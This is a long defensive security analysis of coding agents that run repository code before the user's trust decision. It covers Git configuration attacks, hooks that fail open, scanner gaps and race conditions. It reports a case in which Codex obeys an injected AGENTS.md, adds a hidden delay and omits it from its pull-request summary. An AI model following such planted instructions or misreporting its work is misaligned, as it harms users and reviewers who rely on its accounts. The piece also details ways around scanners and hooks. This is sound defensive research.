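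The other vendors' responses varied widely. The table lists their responses at the time Manifold published its findings. It combines the accounts by paddo and grith with details from Hyrax.

| Agent | Position on 1 September 2026 | Vendor's response to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `core.fsmonitor` | Fixed in 2.1.196 | Closed as a duplicate of a same-day report |
| Claude Code, cloud review | Open in 2.1.252 | Closed as a duplicate of an internal ticket |
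| Codex | Fixed in 0.131.0 | Published three CVEs |
| Cursor | Fixed | Closed as a duplicate; paddo found no advisory |
| Goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 | Acknowledged; CVE with a severity score of 7.0 |
| Grok Build | Open in 1.0.13 | Closed as a duplicate of a report that xAI had dismissed as informative |
| Hermes Agent | Open in 0.21.0 | No assessment after six contacts; has a CVE, assigned without the vendor |
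| Qwen Code | Open in 0.22.3 | Accepted by Alibaba's security team |

#### Why blocking individual settings is fragile

OpenAI's three CVEs each cover a different Git setting. One is `core.fsmonitor`, another tells Git where to find its hooks, and the third can lead Git to run a filter, a program that transforms a file's contents. A vendor that blocks only the setting in the latest report leaves the others available.

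Filters are especially hard to block because an attacker can invent their names, so a fixed list of forbidden settings cannot include them. `.gitattributes` assigns a filter to each file by name, and `.git/config` defines what a filter of that name runs. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes a desktop Git program, made for developers who work with coding agents, that neutralised `core.fsmonitor` and several similar features on every call but could still run an attacker's program through a filter when a developer viewed the changes to a file. The program's source code had a comment acknowledging this gap. The trigger was viewing a change, so this was not a trust prompt failure, but it shows why an agent that waits for the user's decision before running Git is safer than one that runs Git early and tries to make each call safe.

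Overrides are still useful as a second layer, but a vendor that relies on them alone has to keep up with every Git feature that can start a program and apply the full set of overrides to every Git call.

### How serious the vendors think it is

The researchers who find these flaws and the vendors agree more about what the flaws do than about how serious they are. Check Point called its Claude Code findings critical. OffSeq's listing for Check Point Research's *Caught in the Hook* gives CVE-2025-59536 a score of 8.7 out of 10, which is high but not critical, and recorded no known exploitation as of November 2026. That difference is small compared with the disagreement between Cursor and Manifold.

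On 29 July 2026, six days after releasing the fix, Cursor closed Manifold's worktree report as "informative", meaning it saw no security impact. It published no advisory. According to Manifold, Cursor's reasons were that an attack requires the user to clone or open a hostile repository and that the report had not shown a bypass of workspace trust. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for. It also pointed to CVE-2025-64109, an earlier Cursor flaw with a severity score of 8.8, which had the same precondition and allowed a repository file to start an attacker's server.

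Manifold has the stronger case. The need for a user to open the folder should lower a severity score, but not to zero. Both Claude Code advisories on the trust decision have scores of 7.7, which already account for some user involvement and for conditions outside the attacker's control. The scenario is also realistic. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects.

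Cursor's second reason depends on what counts as a bypass. The worktree command ran before the trust prompt, without forging the user's consent or hiding the prompt. Cursor has a point if a bypass means defeating a prompt that the user has already seen. But users rely on the prompt to keep the repository's code from running until they decide, and Cursor's own fix made the command wait for that decision.

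The vendors' doubts are more reasonable for GitSpawn, because the victim must receive a folder with its `.git` directory intact. This makes an attack less likely, but no less harmful if it succeeds. OpenAI acknowledged that the attacker's program runs outside Codex's sandbox, without an approval prompt and with the user's privileges.

These classifications matter to anyone who tracks vulnerabilities through advisories. Cursor's July changelog does not mention the build that fixed the worktree flaw. In the Claude Code changelog, paddo found nothing about Git or the trust prompt in the entries for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and all later versions up to early September. The absence of an advisory is therefore weak evidence that an installed agent has never had this kind of flaw, and staying on a recent version matters even when no advisory recommends an update.

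### A rule for reviewing startup

The cases support a strict rule. Until the user decides whether to trust the folder, the harness must not parse anything from the repository, resolve anything through it or pass any of it to a subprocess.

*Parsing* covers settings files, even when the harness needs only one harmless value from them, such as the permission mode in GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7. *Resolving* covers pointers inside the repository, such as the `commondir` file. *Passing to a subprocess* includes starting any program that will read the repository's configuration itself. The Git commands in GitSpawn contained nothing hostile, but running them in a folder with hostile Git configuration was enough for the attack to work.

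A startup sequence that follows the rule, adapted from Crosley's model, looks like this:

1. Load the user's and the organisation's settings from outside the repository.
2. Compare the folder's path with the saved list of trusted folders, which is also outside the repository.
3. If the folder is not on the list, show the trust prompt and wait.
4. Only after the user accepts, read the project's settings, run Git, start servers and hooks, and send requests that depend on the project.

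If the user declines, the harness can exit or continue in a restricted mode without reading the project's configuration. If the folder is already on the list, the harness skips the third step, so the sequence doesn't protect against changes made after the user granted trust.

Armor1, in *What "Code That Runs Before You Click Trust" Means*, suggests a looser rule that lets the harness parse project files early in a sandbox where they cannot trigger code. This could have contained the programs that Gemini CLI and Cursor started. It would not have helped with the permission mode, because that setting suppressed the prompt without running any code. It would have protected the API key only if the sandbox also stopped the key from reaching project-controlled addresses. The strict rule's drawback is small by comparison, since the agent only learns the branch name a few seconds later.

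A tester can look for violations without access to the harness's source code. The tester repeats the trace used to confirm the inventory, but leaves the trust prompt unanswered for a minute. Every file opened inside the repository, every process started and every network request sent during that minute needs an explanation. The tester then declines the prompt and checks whether any process is still running. Armor1 lists settings, Git, plugins, language servers (helper programs that analyse code for an editor) and the tool's own updater among the likely causes.

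The test needs to be repeated for each way of starting the agent. Cursor's flaw appeared only with the worktree option, and Claude Code's second GitSpawn path appeared only with cloud review, so a test of the ordinary start command would have missed both.

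## Holding the agent back until the check is finished

Only the vendor can fix the order of events before the trust prompt. A team that adds its own scan has another ordering problem. The agent may start before the scan because nothing connects the scan to the agent's startup.

A startup gate removes this race by keeping the agent from starting, or from loading repository files, until a check has passed. In *parcel-rates*, the developer would have waited fourteen seconds and then seen a refusal.

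The gate can be a separate launcher, a restricted mode built into the editor or agent, or a hook. A launcher gives the strongest guarantee because it completes the check before any part of the agent starts.

### The launcher

A launcher is a small program that the developer runs instead of the agent's own command. It follows a fixed sequence:

1. Finish the setup: clone the repository, switch to the right branch and install the dependencies.
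2. Load the check's settings from outside the repository, including its rules, accepted exceptions and time limit.
3. Run the check over every file in the inventory and wait for the result.
4. Continue only if the check returned an explicit pass.
5. Start the agent in the folder that the check covered.

Setup runs before the full check because an install step can write files that the agent will read. A launcher that scanned only before installing would miss the SessionStart hooks that the malicious npm packages planted. But installing can also run malicious code, so a safer launcher scans the fresh clone, installs inside a container that holds no credentials, and then runs the full check.

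The check's settings have to come from outside the repository because an attacker could otherwise add the hostile file to the list of exceptions. The scanner also has to treat the repository as plain data. For example, a launcher that runs Git in a new folder is itself vulnerable to GitSpawn.

At the fourth step, a gate fails closed if it refuses to start the agent when the check hits an error, times out or gives no answer. A common mistake is to write a launcher that stops only when the scanner reports a problem, so the agent starts even if the scanner is missing or has crashed. A launcher that requires a pass does not start the agent after a crash, a timeout, an unreadable file or garbled output.

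Even a well-written launcher protects only the sessions that go through it. An editor extension, a desktop app or a scheduled job may start the agent directly. The trace used to confirm the inventory can show which of these routes exist, and the team then has to redirect or disable each one. A launcher also doesn't protect against files that change after the agent starts.

### Restricted modes

Some editors and agents can open a folder while disabling the features that could run its contents. This lets users check the files first without a separate program, but products differ in which features they disable.

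VS Code's *Workspace Trust* describes one of the stricter versions of this approach. By default, a new folder opens in Restricted Mode and shows a banner instead of immediately asking the developer whether to trust it. The editor disables AI agents in that folder and disables or limits tasks, debugging, extensions and some workspace settings. It also blocks the terminal, because a shell can run a folder's startup files automatically. Even listing the project's tasks prompts the developer to trust the folder. The developer can still read and edit the files, so this mode is good for reviewing them.

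Zed, another code editor, added a similar mode in December 2025, after Mindgard reported that a project's settings could start an MCP server as soon as a user opened the folder. Swanson (2025) explains in *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default* that Zed now waits until the user trusts a new project's folder before it parses or applies the settings file, or starts the language servers or MCP servers configured there. Leaving the file unparsed satisfies the strict rule for startup, at least for that file.

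CoCo Desktop, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, replaces its chat panel with a request for trust. According to Snowflake's *Security*, the agent's file access, hooks, MCP servers, project skills and AGENTS.md instructions stay off until the user agrees. This restricted mode is still a preview feature. The built-in terminal works even in restricted mode, so a developer can run hostile code by hand.

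Gemini CLI is less strict. In an untrusted folder, it ignores the project's settings but still runs, in what Google describes as a "safe mode" where the agent asks before every tool call. This blocks much of what an attacker could do through the project's configuration, but the model is still exposed to hostile text in any file it reads.

In all of these modes, a person lifts the restrictions and no scan result is required, so a developer can click "trust" while the scan is still running or without starting one. A team that relies on a restricted mode therefore needs either a rule that nobody grants trust before the scan has passed or a launcher that opens the editor only afterwards.

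They also have exceptions that can bypass the decision. In VS Code and Zed, trusting a parent folder also trusts everything beneath it, and both have a setting that turns the protection off. VS Code's documentation warns that a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode, and suggests keeping trusted projects under one parent folder and unfamiliar ones under another. This separation works as long as nobody clones a stranger's project into the trusted folder.

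### Which hooks can stop anything

The harness already runs hooks at startup, so they are a convenient place to add a check. But a hook can stop an action only if the harness waits for the hook's result and acts on it. Claude Code does this for some events but not others.

A command hook reports its result through an exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. In Claude Code, 0 means success and 2 means "block". Anthropic lists the effect of exit code 2 for each event. These are the ones that matter most for a gate:

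| Event | When it fires | Effect of exit code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SessionStart | When a session starts or resumes, and after a clear or compaction | Shows an error to the user, and the session continues |
| InstructionsLoaded | When a CLAUDE.md or rules file enters the context | None |
| UserPromptSubmit | Before the model receives a prompt | Blocks the prompt |
| PreToolUse | Before a tool call requested by the model | Blocks the call |
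| ConfigChange | When a settings or skill file changes during a session | Keeps the change out of the running session, except for managed policy files |

The two events that sound most suitable for a startup check cannot block anything. Claude Code waits for SessionStart hooks to finish before the model first responds, so a scan there can delay the model, but the session continues even if the scan finds a problem.

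Another weakness of scanning in a SessionStart hook is that Claude Code runs all the hooks matching an event in parallel. Anthropic warns that a refusal from one does not stop the others. In *parcel-rates*, a scanning hook and the hostile `setup.sh` would start together, so the script could finish before the scan did.

A team could use a SessionStart hook to scan the folder and save the result outside the repository, and a UserPromptSubmit hook to reject every prompt until it finds a passing result. This could keep hostile text from the model, but it would come too late for attacks through the project's configuration, because the project's own hooks and servers may already have started.

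PreToolUse can stop only tool calls that the model makes, so it doesn't cover the harness's own startup work. It also misses files that the user mentions with an `@` sign, because Claude Code normally inserts their contents into the prompt without a tool call.

ConfigChange is useful after startup for settings and skills, but its listed sources don't include `.mcp.json` or CLAUDE.md. Blocking a change leaves the edited file on disk, so the next session may read it at startup, when ConfigChange offers no protection. Claude Code records a blocked change only in its debug log, so the hook needs its own way to alert someone.

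#### Hooks that fail open

Most Claude Code hooks fail open by default. If a PreToolUse hook crashes, or the path to its script is mistyped, the tool call normally goes ahead. The call also goes ahead if the hook exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, unless the hook also printed a valid refusal. If a command hook hangs, Claude Code cancels it after ten minutes by default, and the call continues through the normal permission rules.

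Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code lets a team set `onFailure` to `"block"` on a command or HTTP hook. If the hook fails to start, times out, or returns an unexpected exit code or invalid output, Claude Code then responds as it would to exit code 2 on that event. This makes a PreToolUse check fail closed. The setting cannot make a SessionStart or InstructionsLoaded hook hold the agent back, because exit code 2 doesn't block anything on those events. It also has no effect on hooks that run in the background.

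Anthropic suggests testing a hook by removing its script and asking the agent to run a harmless command. If the command runs, the hook fails open.

A repository may also be able to turn the hook off. The `disableAllHooks` setting follows the usual order of precedence, in which a project's settings override the user's. Anthropic gives the example of a project that turns hooks back on after the user has disabled them. By the same rule, a trusted project that sets the value to `true` would probably disable a scanning hook in the user's settings. A security hook therefore belongs in managed settings, which an administrator controls, because a project can't disable hooks there.

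#### A true race in Cursor

A Cursor bug shows what can happen when a harness doesn't wait for a startup hook. In the forum thread *Agent ignores sessionStart hook context*, a user of version 3.14.7 on Windows tested a hook that adds text to the model's context at the start of a chat. The user had the hook supply a made-up marker, then asked the model for it in the first message. Cursor logged that it had merged the hook's response, but the model often didn't have the marker.

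The user identified two ways this could happen. The hook could finish before the chat was ready to receive its text, and Cursor would silently drop it. Or the user could send the first message before Cursor had added the text. Cursor's staff confirmed the timing problem but gave no date for a fix. They said that waiting a couple of seconds would make the second failure less likely but would not rule it out.

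This is a true race, whereas most of the pre-trust flaws come from a fixed order of steps. The user found that extra startup hooks imported from Claude Code's settings made the failure almost certain, presumably because they slowed the hook down. The problem did not appear on the user's Linux machine, so a test on one computer could easily have missed it.

The bug affected added context, and nobody in the thread was using the hook as a security check. But a team might use the same mechanism to warn the model about a suspicious file. The log would then show a successful delivery even if the first request had gone out without the warning.

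### CloneGuard as a worked case

CloneGuard is a tool that scans repositories for prompt injection and screens an agent's tool calls. It combines a launcher with hooks, in four layers that CloneGuard's *Architecture Overview* numbers from zero:

- Layer 0 scans high-priority and medium-priority files before the agent starts, and blocks the launch if it makes a critical finding.
- Layer 1 scans instruction files when the agent loads them, using the InstructionsLoaded event.
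- Layer 2 scans the output of tools, in case the agent has just read a file with hostile instructions in it.
- Layer 3 checks tool calls before they run. It blocks writes to protected files, scans text bound for sensitive files such as `package.json`, and warns about build commands.

The stated reason for scanning before launch is that repository contents cannot disable a check that runs before the agent reads any of them. This is sound for Layer 0, but CloneGuard also claims that repository contents cannot disable the tool as a whole, because it works through hooks. That broader claim is doubtful, because a trusted project's `disableAllHooks` setting should be able to switch off hooks that a user installs in personal settings.

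Layer 1 can log a hostile CLAUDE.md or alert someone, but it cannot keep the file out of the model's context. According to Claude Code's current documentation, InstructionsLoaded hooks run asynchronously, and Claude Code ignores their exit codes and discards their output. Layer 1 therefore cannot enforce the "hard block" that CloneGuard describes for a high-severity finding in an instruction file. CloneGuard also lists `.cursorrules` among the files this layer scans, but InstructionsLoaded fires only for CLAUDE.md and rules files.

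Users who count on Layer 1 to stop a bad file therefore depend on the other layers. Layer 0 can catch the file if it was present at launch. Otherwise, Layer 3 may catch the harmful tool call the file leads to.

#### Speed and the dry-run default

CloneGuard uses three detection methods, and a strong enough result from any one of them counts as a detection. Matching against 240 text patterns takes under 50 milliseconds. A small language model that classifies passages takes about 16 milliseconds per sample, and a monitor that looks for suspicious sequences of actions takes under half a millisecond per event. Classifying 500 samples from a repository would therefore take about eight seconds. Developers would probably tolerate that at startup, but they will try to avoid a gate they find too slow.

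However, CloneGuard runs in dry-run mode by default, which logs problems without enforcing anything. This is a reasonable way to find false alarms before they interrupt people's work, but a team could see detections in the log and wrongly assume that the tool is holding the agent back. According to its description, Layer 0 blocks the launch, but it's unclear whether the dry-run default applies there too. A team could check by launching the agent in a test repository containing a file that should trigger a critical finding.

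#### What the scanner misses

A gate that always waits for its scanner to finish still lets through everything the scanner misses. CloneGuard's *Limitations* reports that 16.7% of the attacks Claude wrote to evade detection succeeded. The successful ones imitated bureaucratic documentation. *Limitations* doesn't give the number of attempts, so the figure may come from a small test.

Even if the figure is right, it describes a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent one-in-six chance of success, an attacker with four attempts would have a chance of

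1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 52%

of getting at least one past the scanner. An attacker who can run the scanner privately does not need luck at all, and can revise the text until it passes.

The classifier also has trouble detecting a short attack in a long file. It represents a passage by averaging the values it computes for each piece of text, a method called mean pooling. If 20 of 400 pieces are hostile, they make up only 5% of the average, and the ordinary text can hide them. CloneGuard calls this an architectural limitation. Instructions such as "remove the input validation" are hard to classify because a legitimate project might contain them.

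Scanning for hostile text also works poorly against attacks through configuration files, because these attacks don't need persuasive text. It is more reliable to reject any hook, server, pre-approved command or environment value in these files that nobody has reviewed. The gate then only has to detect the entry, which is much easier than judging whether it is malicious. The reviewer still has to read any script the entry refers to.

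CloneGuard does not claim that its tool is a complete defence. The tool is not a sandbox and does not monitor what a command does after approval, so CloneGuard recommends using it alongside restricted permissions, network isolation and read-only containers for untrusted repositories.

### TrustFall and the wording of trust prompts

For developers without a gate of their own, the trust prompt is often the last barrier before the repository's programs start. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) examines how much information that prompt gives them. The researcher, Rony Utevsky, tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four could start MCP servers defined by the project as soon as the user accepted the prompt, and all four preselected the option to trust the folder.

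The prompts differed in how clearly they described the consequences. Gemini CLI listed the project's servers by name. Cursor warned about MCP servers without listing them, while Claude Code and Copilot CLI displayed a general question about trusting the folder.

Most of the study concerns Claude Code 2.1.129. Before version 2.1, the trust prompt included a warning that the project's MCP file could execute code and an option to trust the folder with MCP switched off. The newer prompt had neither. Even after the fix for CVE-2025-59536, the project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers, so no second question followed the trust prompt.

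Adversa AI also found that Claude Code treated risky settings inconsistently. If a project asked for `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code showed a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. It showed no such warning when a project approved its own MCP servers, although those servers run outside any sandbox and start without the model deciding to start them.

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. In its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration, and anything that runs afterwards has the user's permission. It said the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning added protection for one of them. Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that users cannot give informed consent to something the prompt doesn't show them.

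Adversa is right about the wording, because an ordinary user would not learn from "Trust this folder" that a program from the folder will be able to read their SSH keys. But a better prompt would not replace a check. Even Gemini CLI's list shows only that a server called "linter" is about to start, so the user still has to find out what it does.

Anthropic says Claude Code's prompt now lists the commands a project would pre-approve and the extra folders it would open to the agent. The list doesn't include MCP servers, which Anthropic says have their own approval prompt that some sessions skip. It is unclear whether a project's settings can still approve a server in place of the user in current versions. A team can test this by adding a harmless server and the setting that approves it to a test repository.

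### Runs with nobody present

Many teams use coding agents in continuous integration (CI), where a server builds and tests each proposed change and nobody is there to answer a trust prompt.

Adversa AI tested Anthropic's official GitHub action for Claude Code. The action had no terminal to show a trust prompt in, and it automatically enabled the project's MCP servers, so a pull request containing a malicious MCP file was enough for an attack. In a test repository, the researchers received the runner's environment variables, including a secret planted for the test, seconds after the workflow started.

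Claude Code's documentation confirms that a non-interactive run, started with the `-p` option or through Anthropic's software development kit, never shows the trust prompt and treats the folder as trusted for hooks in settings files. Those hooks run even in a folder that nobody has ever trusted. A project's pre-approved commands and the hooks in its subagent files still take effect only after someone has accepted the prompt. Oddly, this means the harness may run a program from the repository even though it does not let the same repository pre-approve a tool call.

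Anthropic's argument about consent is weaker when a workflow runs the agent. The person who wrote the workflow chose to run the agent, and the documentation tells them to review the project's settings first. But they made that choice once, and each pull request can bring different settings. Claude Code already handles background sessions more safely, because the command exits with an error if a script tries to start one in an untrusted folder. Gemini CLI also now requires explicit trust in automated runs.

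#### Safer startup options

For an unattended run over someone else's repository, Anthropic suggests several startup options. Two of them cover most of the inventory, but each leaves something out:

- `--setting-sources user` makes Claude Code ignore the project's settings files and its `.mcp.json`.
- `--bare` skips the project's hooks, skills, custom commands, subagents, plugins and MCP servers. Anthropic adds that it also skips CLAUDE.md and auto memory.

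On its own, `--bare` still applies the environment values in the project's settings, so a bare run may remain vulnerable to Datadog's attack with a false `git`. Using both options together should prevent this, and a trace can confirm it. The `disableAllHooks` setting has to go on the command line for that run, because the project can turn hooks back on if they are only turned off in the user's settings.

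A CI job also needs a check on the pull request. Adversa AI recommends one that fails when a change adds or edits `.mcp.json`, so that a person reviews the file before the agent runs. The check's definition should come from the main branch so that the pull request can't change it. Adversa's simpler advice is to run the agent on code from an untrusted pull request only after someone has reviewed and merged it. If that is impractical, the machine that runs the agent should hold no deployment keys, signing certificates or production credentials.

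#### Managed settings

Managed settings are a more lasting remedy, on developers' machines as well as in CI. An administrator stores them outside the repository, and they override user settings, project settings and command-line options. Adversa recommends using them to turn off automatic approval of project servers, limit approvals to a named list and fix the set of pre-approved commands. A separate setting, `allowManagedHooksOnly`, blocks user and project hooks but lets the organisation's own hooks run. Anthropic says administrators can also restrict everyone to an approved set of MCP servers or disable MCP entirely.

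These settings remove some of the most direct ways for a repository to start a program, whether or not a scanner would have recognised it. They don't address other items in the inventory, including hostile text in instruction files and the search path that a project can set.

Few organisations seem to use these managed settings. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Alex Polyakov, chief technology officer of the security firm Adversa, said the company had not often seen a secure managed configuration and had more often seen the opposite. This is one firm's impression rather than a survey finding. An individual developer can use the same protection, because Claude Code reads a managed settings file from a fixed location on the machine even if no company administers the machine.

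## Giving the agent the same contents that were checked

A startup gate ensures that files are scanned before the agent starts, but they can still change afterward. Suppose a developer opens *parcel-rates* at 10:20 through a launcher that scans everything first, and the scan passes the harmless `setup.sh`. At 10:30 an update replaces the script with the hostile version. At 10:45 Claude Code condenses the conversation, which triggers the SessionStart hook again, and the hook runs the new script, which was never scanned.

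### A clean repository and a hostile AGENTS.md

The file that an agent obeys may not even exist when someone checks the repository. The AI Red Team at NVIDIA, the chip company, demonstrated this with Codex and published the case in April 2026. The repository held a small program in the Go language and no harmful instructions, but the program used a library that the attacker controlled. The attack had four steps:

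1. The setup script tidied the project's list of dependencies, which is routine.
2. The build step ran the library, whose code wrote a new AGENTS.md into the project folder.
3. Codex found the file and treated it as project instructions. The text claimed priority over the user's prompt and redirected the task.
4. Codex added a five-minute delay to the program, with a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention it. The summary of the resulting pull request left the delay out.

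A scan of the commit or a scan between the setup script and the build would not have found AGENTS.md. A scan after the build could have caught it, but if the agent runs the build itself, no scan before launch can find the file.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency. On 19 August, it concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk, and it planned no changes. The attacker's library could already run code, so it could do damage without the agent. NVIDIA called OpenAI's assessment fair.

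OpenAI is right about the machine where the build runs. The library could have edited the source files directly, and it would also run wherever the finished program runs. The agent adds a change fitted to the developer's request, with a misleading summary attached. NVIDIA made a similar point in its correspondence and also noted the limits of reviewing changes by hand. Anyone who read the code could still see the delay.

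OpenAI has since changed its position somewhat. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, it responded to a later finding about writable AGENTS.md files by hardening its repository workflows and documenting AGENTS.md as an untrusted input.

### How old a passed check becomes

In an invented scenario, *Parcel-rates* has grown to 500 files, and the scanner treats each as one sample. It reads each file just before classifying it, and the launcher starts the agent as soon as the last file passes. CloneGuard reports that its classifier takes 16 milliseconds per sample. At that speed the scan takes eight seconds, so the first file's result is about eight seconds old when the agent starts. The last file scanned is the CLAUDE.md in the subfolder for foreign postage, and its result is 40 minutes old when the agent first opens that subfolder.

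| File | Scanner reads it | Agent uses it | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file scanned | 10:00:00 | 10:00:08 | 8 seconds |
| Nested CLAUDE.md, scanned last | 10:00:08 | 10:40:08 | 2,400 seconds |

If the nested file had been first in the queue, its window would have been 2,408 seconds, and a scanner twice as fast would have cut that only to 2,404 seconds. Speeding up the scanner is therefore a poor way to protect files that load late. It makes more sense to stop the files from changing, or to make the agent use the copy that the scanner read.

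### Five remedies

The costs and weaknesses differ enough that a team will probably combine several of these.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan again just before launch | The scanner sees changes made since the last scan | Another eight seconds in the scenario | Files can change during the scan and after launch |
| Check out one commit by its hash | The scanner and the agent start from the same tracked files | A new check for every new commit | It doesn't cover untracked files or later edits |
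| Read-only mount of a snapshot | The files in it stay the same all session | Disk space, and the agent can't edit them | Someone can write to the storage underneath |
| Pass the scanned text to the model | The model starts with exactly the text that passed | A custom launcher and no automatic loading | The model may open the file on disk anyway, and scripts need another control |
| Check at the moment of reading | Late loads get a fresh check | Software tied to one system and agent version | It can stop working silently, or check one copy while the agent uses another |

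#### Scanning again

A second scan is useful when the first one ran before the project's setup, but it adds little if nothing runs between the two. Even with a second scan, the agent still reads the first file at launch, eight seconds after the check, and the nested file 40 minutes later.

#### Checking out one commit

Git identifies each commit by a hash that depends on the contents of every tracked file, so changing a tracked file results in a different commit hash. If the scanner and the agent use the same hash, they start from the same file versions. A branch name such as `main` doesn't guarantee this, because it may point to another commit a minute later.

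The guarantee does not cover changes made after checkout. NVIDIA's hostile AGENTS.md was untracked, meaning Git had no record of it, so the commit hash would have been correct throughout the attack. Checking out a commit in an existing folder also leaves old untracked files in place, so the launcher should use a new folder. NVIDIA also recommends specifying exact versions of dependencies. This keeps out a later malicious release, but if the chosen version is already malicious, every build will include it.

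Some harmful content never enters the folder before it runs. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration by 0DIN in which Claude Code followed ordinary setup instructions and ran a suggested fix for an error. The fix started a script that fetched and executed an outside command, giving the attacker remote control of the machine. The attack would have worked even if the repository had been identical at check and use. Preventing this requires network restrictions or a reviewer who notices that the script runs whatever it downloads.

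A CI job can instead take its sensitive files from a revision the team already trusts. Anthropic did this in its GitHub action after Adversa AI showed that a pull request could supply a malicious MCP file. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* (2026), version 1.0.74 restores `.claude/` and `.mcp.json` from the pull request's base branch, the branch it would merge into, before Claude Code starts. An attacker can no longer introduce a server or a hook through those files.

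The description doesn't mention a CLAUDE.md in the main folder or scripts kept elsewhere. If a trusted hook calls `setup.sh` from the main folder, the pull request may still supply its own `setup.sh`. A team that copies this approach has to restore the scripts along with the settings that name them.

#### Mounting a snapshot read-only

A snapshot is a fixed copy of the repository that nothing outside the check can alter. The launcher makes the copy, scans it, and gives it to the agent through a read-only mount, which is a view of the files that does not allow writes. The nested CLAUDE.md is then unchanged 40 minutes after the scan, so the 2,400-second window no longer matters.

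The launcher has to copy the working folder first and then scan the copy. If it scans the folder before copying it, any change made between the two steps ends up in the copy unchecked. Mounting the working folder read-only is also not enough, because this only blocks writes made through the mount. A `git pull` in another terminal can still change the files.

On Windows, a program can open a file and refuse to let others write to it, and developers have often assumed that the file's contents then stay the same. The filesystem enforces this refusal. In *Introducing a New Vulnerability Class*, Landau, a researcher at the security company Elastic, shows that the assumption fails when the file is on a network share, because the server may ignore the rule and change the file anyway. Landau calls this "false file immutability".

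In Landau's attack, Windows checked the signature on a security catalogue, a signed list of approved programs. The attacker's storage device supplied a genuine catalogue for the check. The attacker then made Windows discard the copy in memory, so Windows fetched the data again to read the list, without reopening the file. This time the device supplied a version that approved a malicious driver.

Microsoft was told of the flaw in February 2024 and released a fix that May. The fix locks the file's contents in physical memory so that Windows doesn't have to fetch them again. Landau's other remedy is to copy the file into private memory once, then check and use only that copy.

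This attack targeted the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, not a coding agent. But developers keep repositories on network drives and in synchronised folders, where another machine controls the stored files. A launcher should copy such a repository to local storage and scan the copy, because the other machine can still change the original even if it is locked or marked read-only.

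#### Passing the scanned text to the model

For instruction files, the launcher can avoid the second read. It reads CLAUDE.md into memory, scans that text and gives the same text to the model. Later changes to the file on disk do not affect the instructions the model starts with.

Claude Code has the necessary options. Anthropic's *CLI reference* confirms that `--bare` skips the automatic search for CLAUDE.md. The guide *CLI Flags and Environment Variables* lists ways to give a bare session its instructions, either as text or by naming a file. Passing text is safer because Claude Code would have to read a named file from disk again. If the text is too long to pass directly, the launcher can write it to a private file that neither the project nor the agent can change.

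A bare session is less convenient for the developer. According to the same guide, it needs an API key or a script that supplies one, and doesn't use an ordinary account login. Nested CLAUDE.md files no longer load automatically, so the launcher has to include them from the start or do without them. The guide also offers an option for adding folders that contain CLAUDE.md files, but that would bring back the read from disk.

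This also does not stop the model from opening the original CLAUDE.md with a file tool, and it covers only text. Scripts, server programs and the environment values that a bare session still accepts need a snapshot or another control.

### Checking at the moment of reading

A check that runs whenever the agent reads a file would cover files loaded late without freezing the whole folder. Debois built a trial version for Claude Code on macOS, called context-filter, and described it in *Intercepting Prompt Injection at the Syscall Level* on jedi.be. Context-filter adds a small library to the Claude Code process that intercepts the functions for opening, reading and closing files. When Claude Code opens a file with a name such as CLAUDE.md or SKILL.md, the library reads the whole file and scans it. If it finds suspicious text, it puts a warning before the contents it returns.

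This works in principle because the scan and the agent can use the same buffered text. If a filter scanned the file and then let Claude Code read it again from disk, the file could change between the scan and the second read.

However, context-filter is a weak defence. It only warns the model, which still receives the hostile text, and that text may include an instruction to ignore the warning. The built-in scanner has 24 patterns, and the two optional machine-learning scanners each miss some kinds of attack. The filter's list of filenames doesn't include AGENTS.md, which Claude Code now reads in some projects. It also doesn't check tool output or web pages.

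The filter's dependence on the agent's internals is a bigger obstacle. The filter broke when Anthropic moved Claude Code from Node.js to a native program built with Bun. macOS blocked the library from loading into the new program but showed no error, so Claude Code ran normally without the protection. After Debois worked around that, the filter still missed reads because Bun used different versions of the system functions. Users have to repeat the workaround after every Claude Code update. A team using such a filter should therefore open a test file at each launch and stop if the warning doesn't appear.

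#### Why interception can have a race of its own

Security tools have tried to control programs this way for decades. When a program uses a system call to ask the kernel to open a file or make a connection, a wrapper inspects the call before the kernel carries it out. Watson found in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) that many wrappers check one request while the kernel carries out another.

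A program usually passes a number to the kernel directly, but for a file path it passes the memory address where the path is stored. The wrapper copies the path from that address and checks it. The kernel later makes its own copy from the same address. If another part of the program changes the path between the two copies, the wrapper approves one file and the kernel opens another. This is the old Unix flaw, except that the change happens in memory instead of on disk.

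Watson broke protections in three wrapper systems. In one, GSWTK, 16 of the 23 wrappers examined had at least one vulnerability. The gap between check and use in GSWTK often lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about 1.6 to 4.7 microseconds on the test machine. Another system, Systrace, had gaps of over 100,000 cycles because it passed each decision to a separate program. The attacks succeeded every time on both, and the shorter gap made no measurable difference to the attacker's effort, which is strong evidence against relying on a quick check.

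Some attacks falsified the log rather than changing what was accessed. With a test version of the administrator tool Sudo, Watson changed a command's text while Systrace was still handling the request to start it, so the log showed a different command from the one that ran. A trace of an agent's activity can be falsified in the same way if it depends on a wrapper and a hostile program is running.

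Watson's attacker controls the program that makes the calls. Context-filter's attacker may only have written a hostile CLAUDE.md, which doesn't let them alter Claude Code's memory. The danger is greater when a wrapper has to restrain an untrusted build script or MCP server, because either can race against its own calls.

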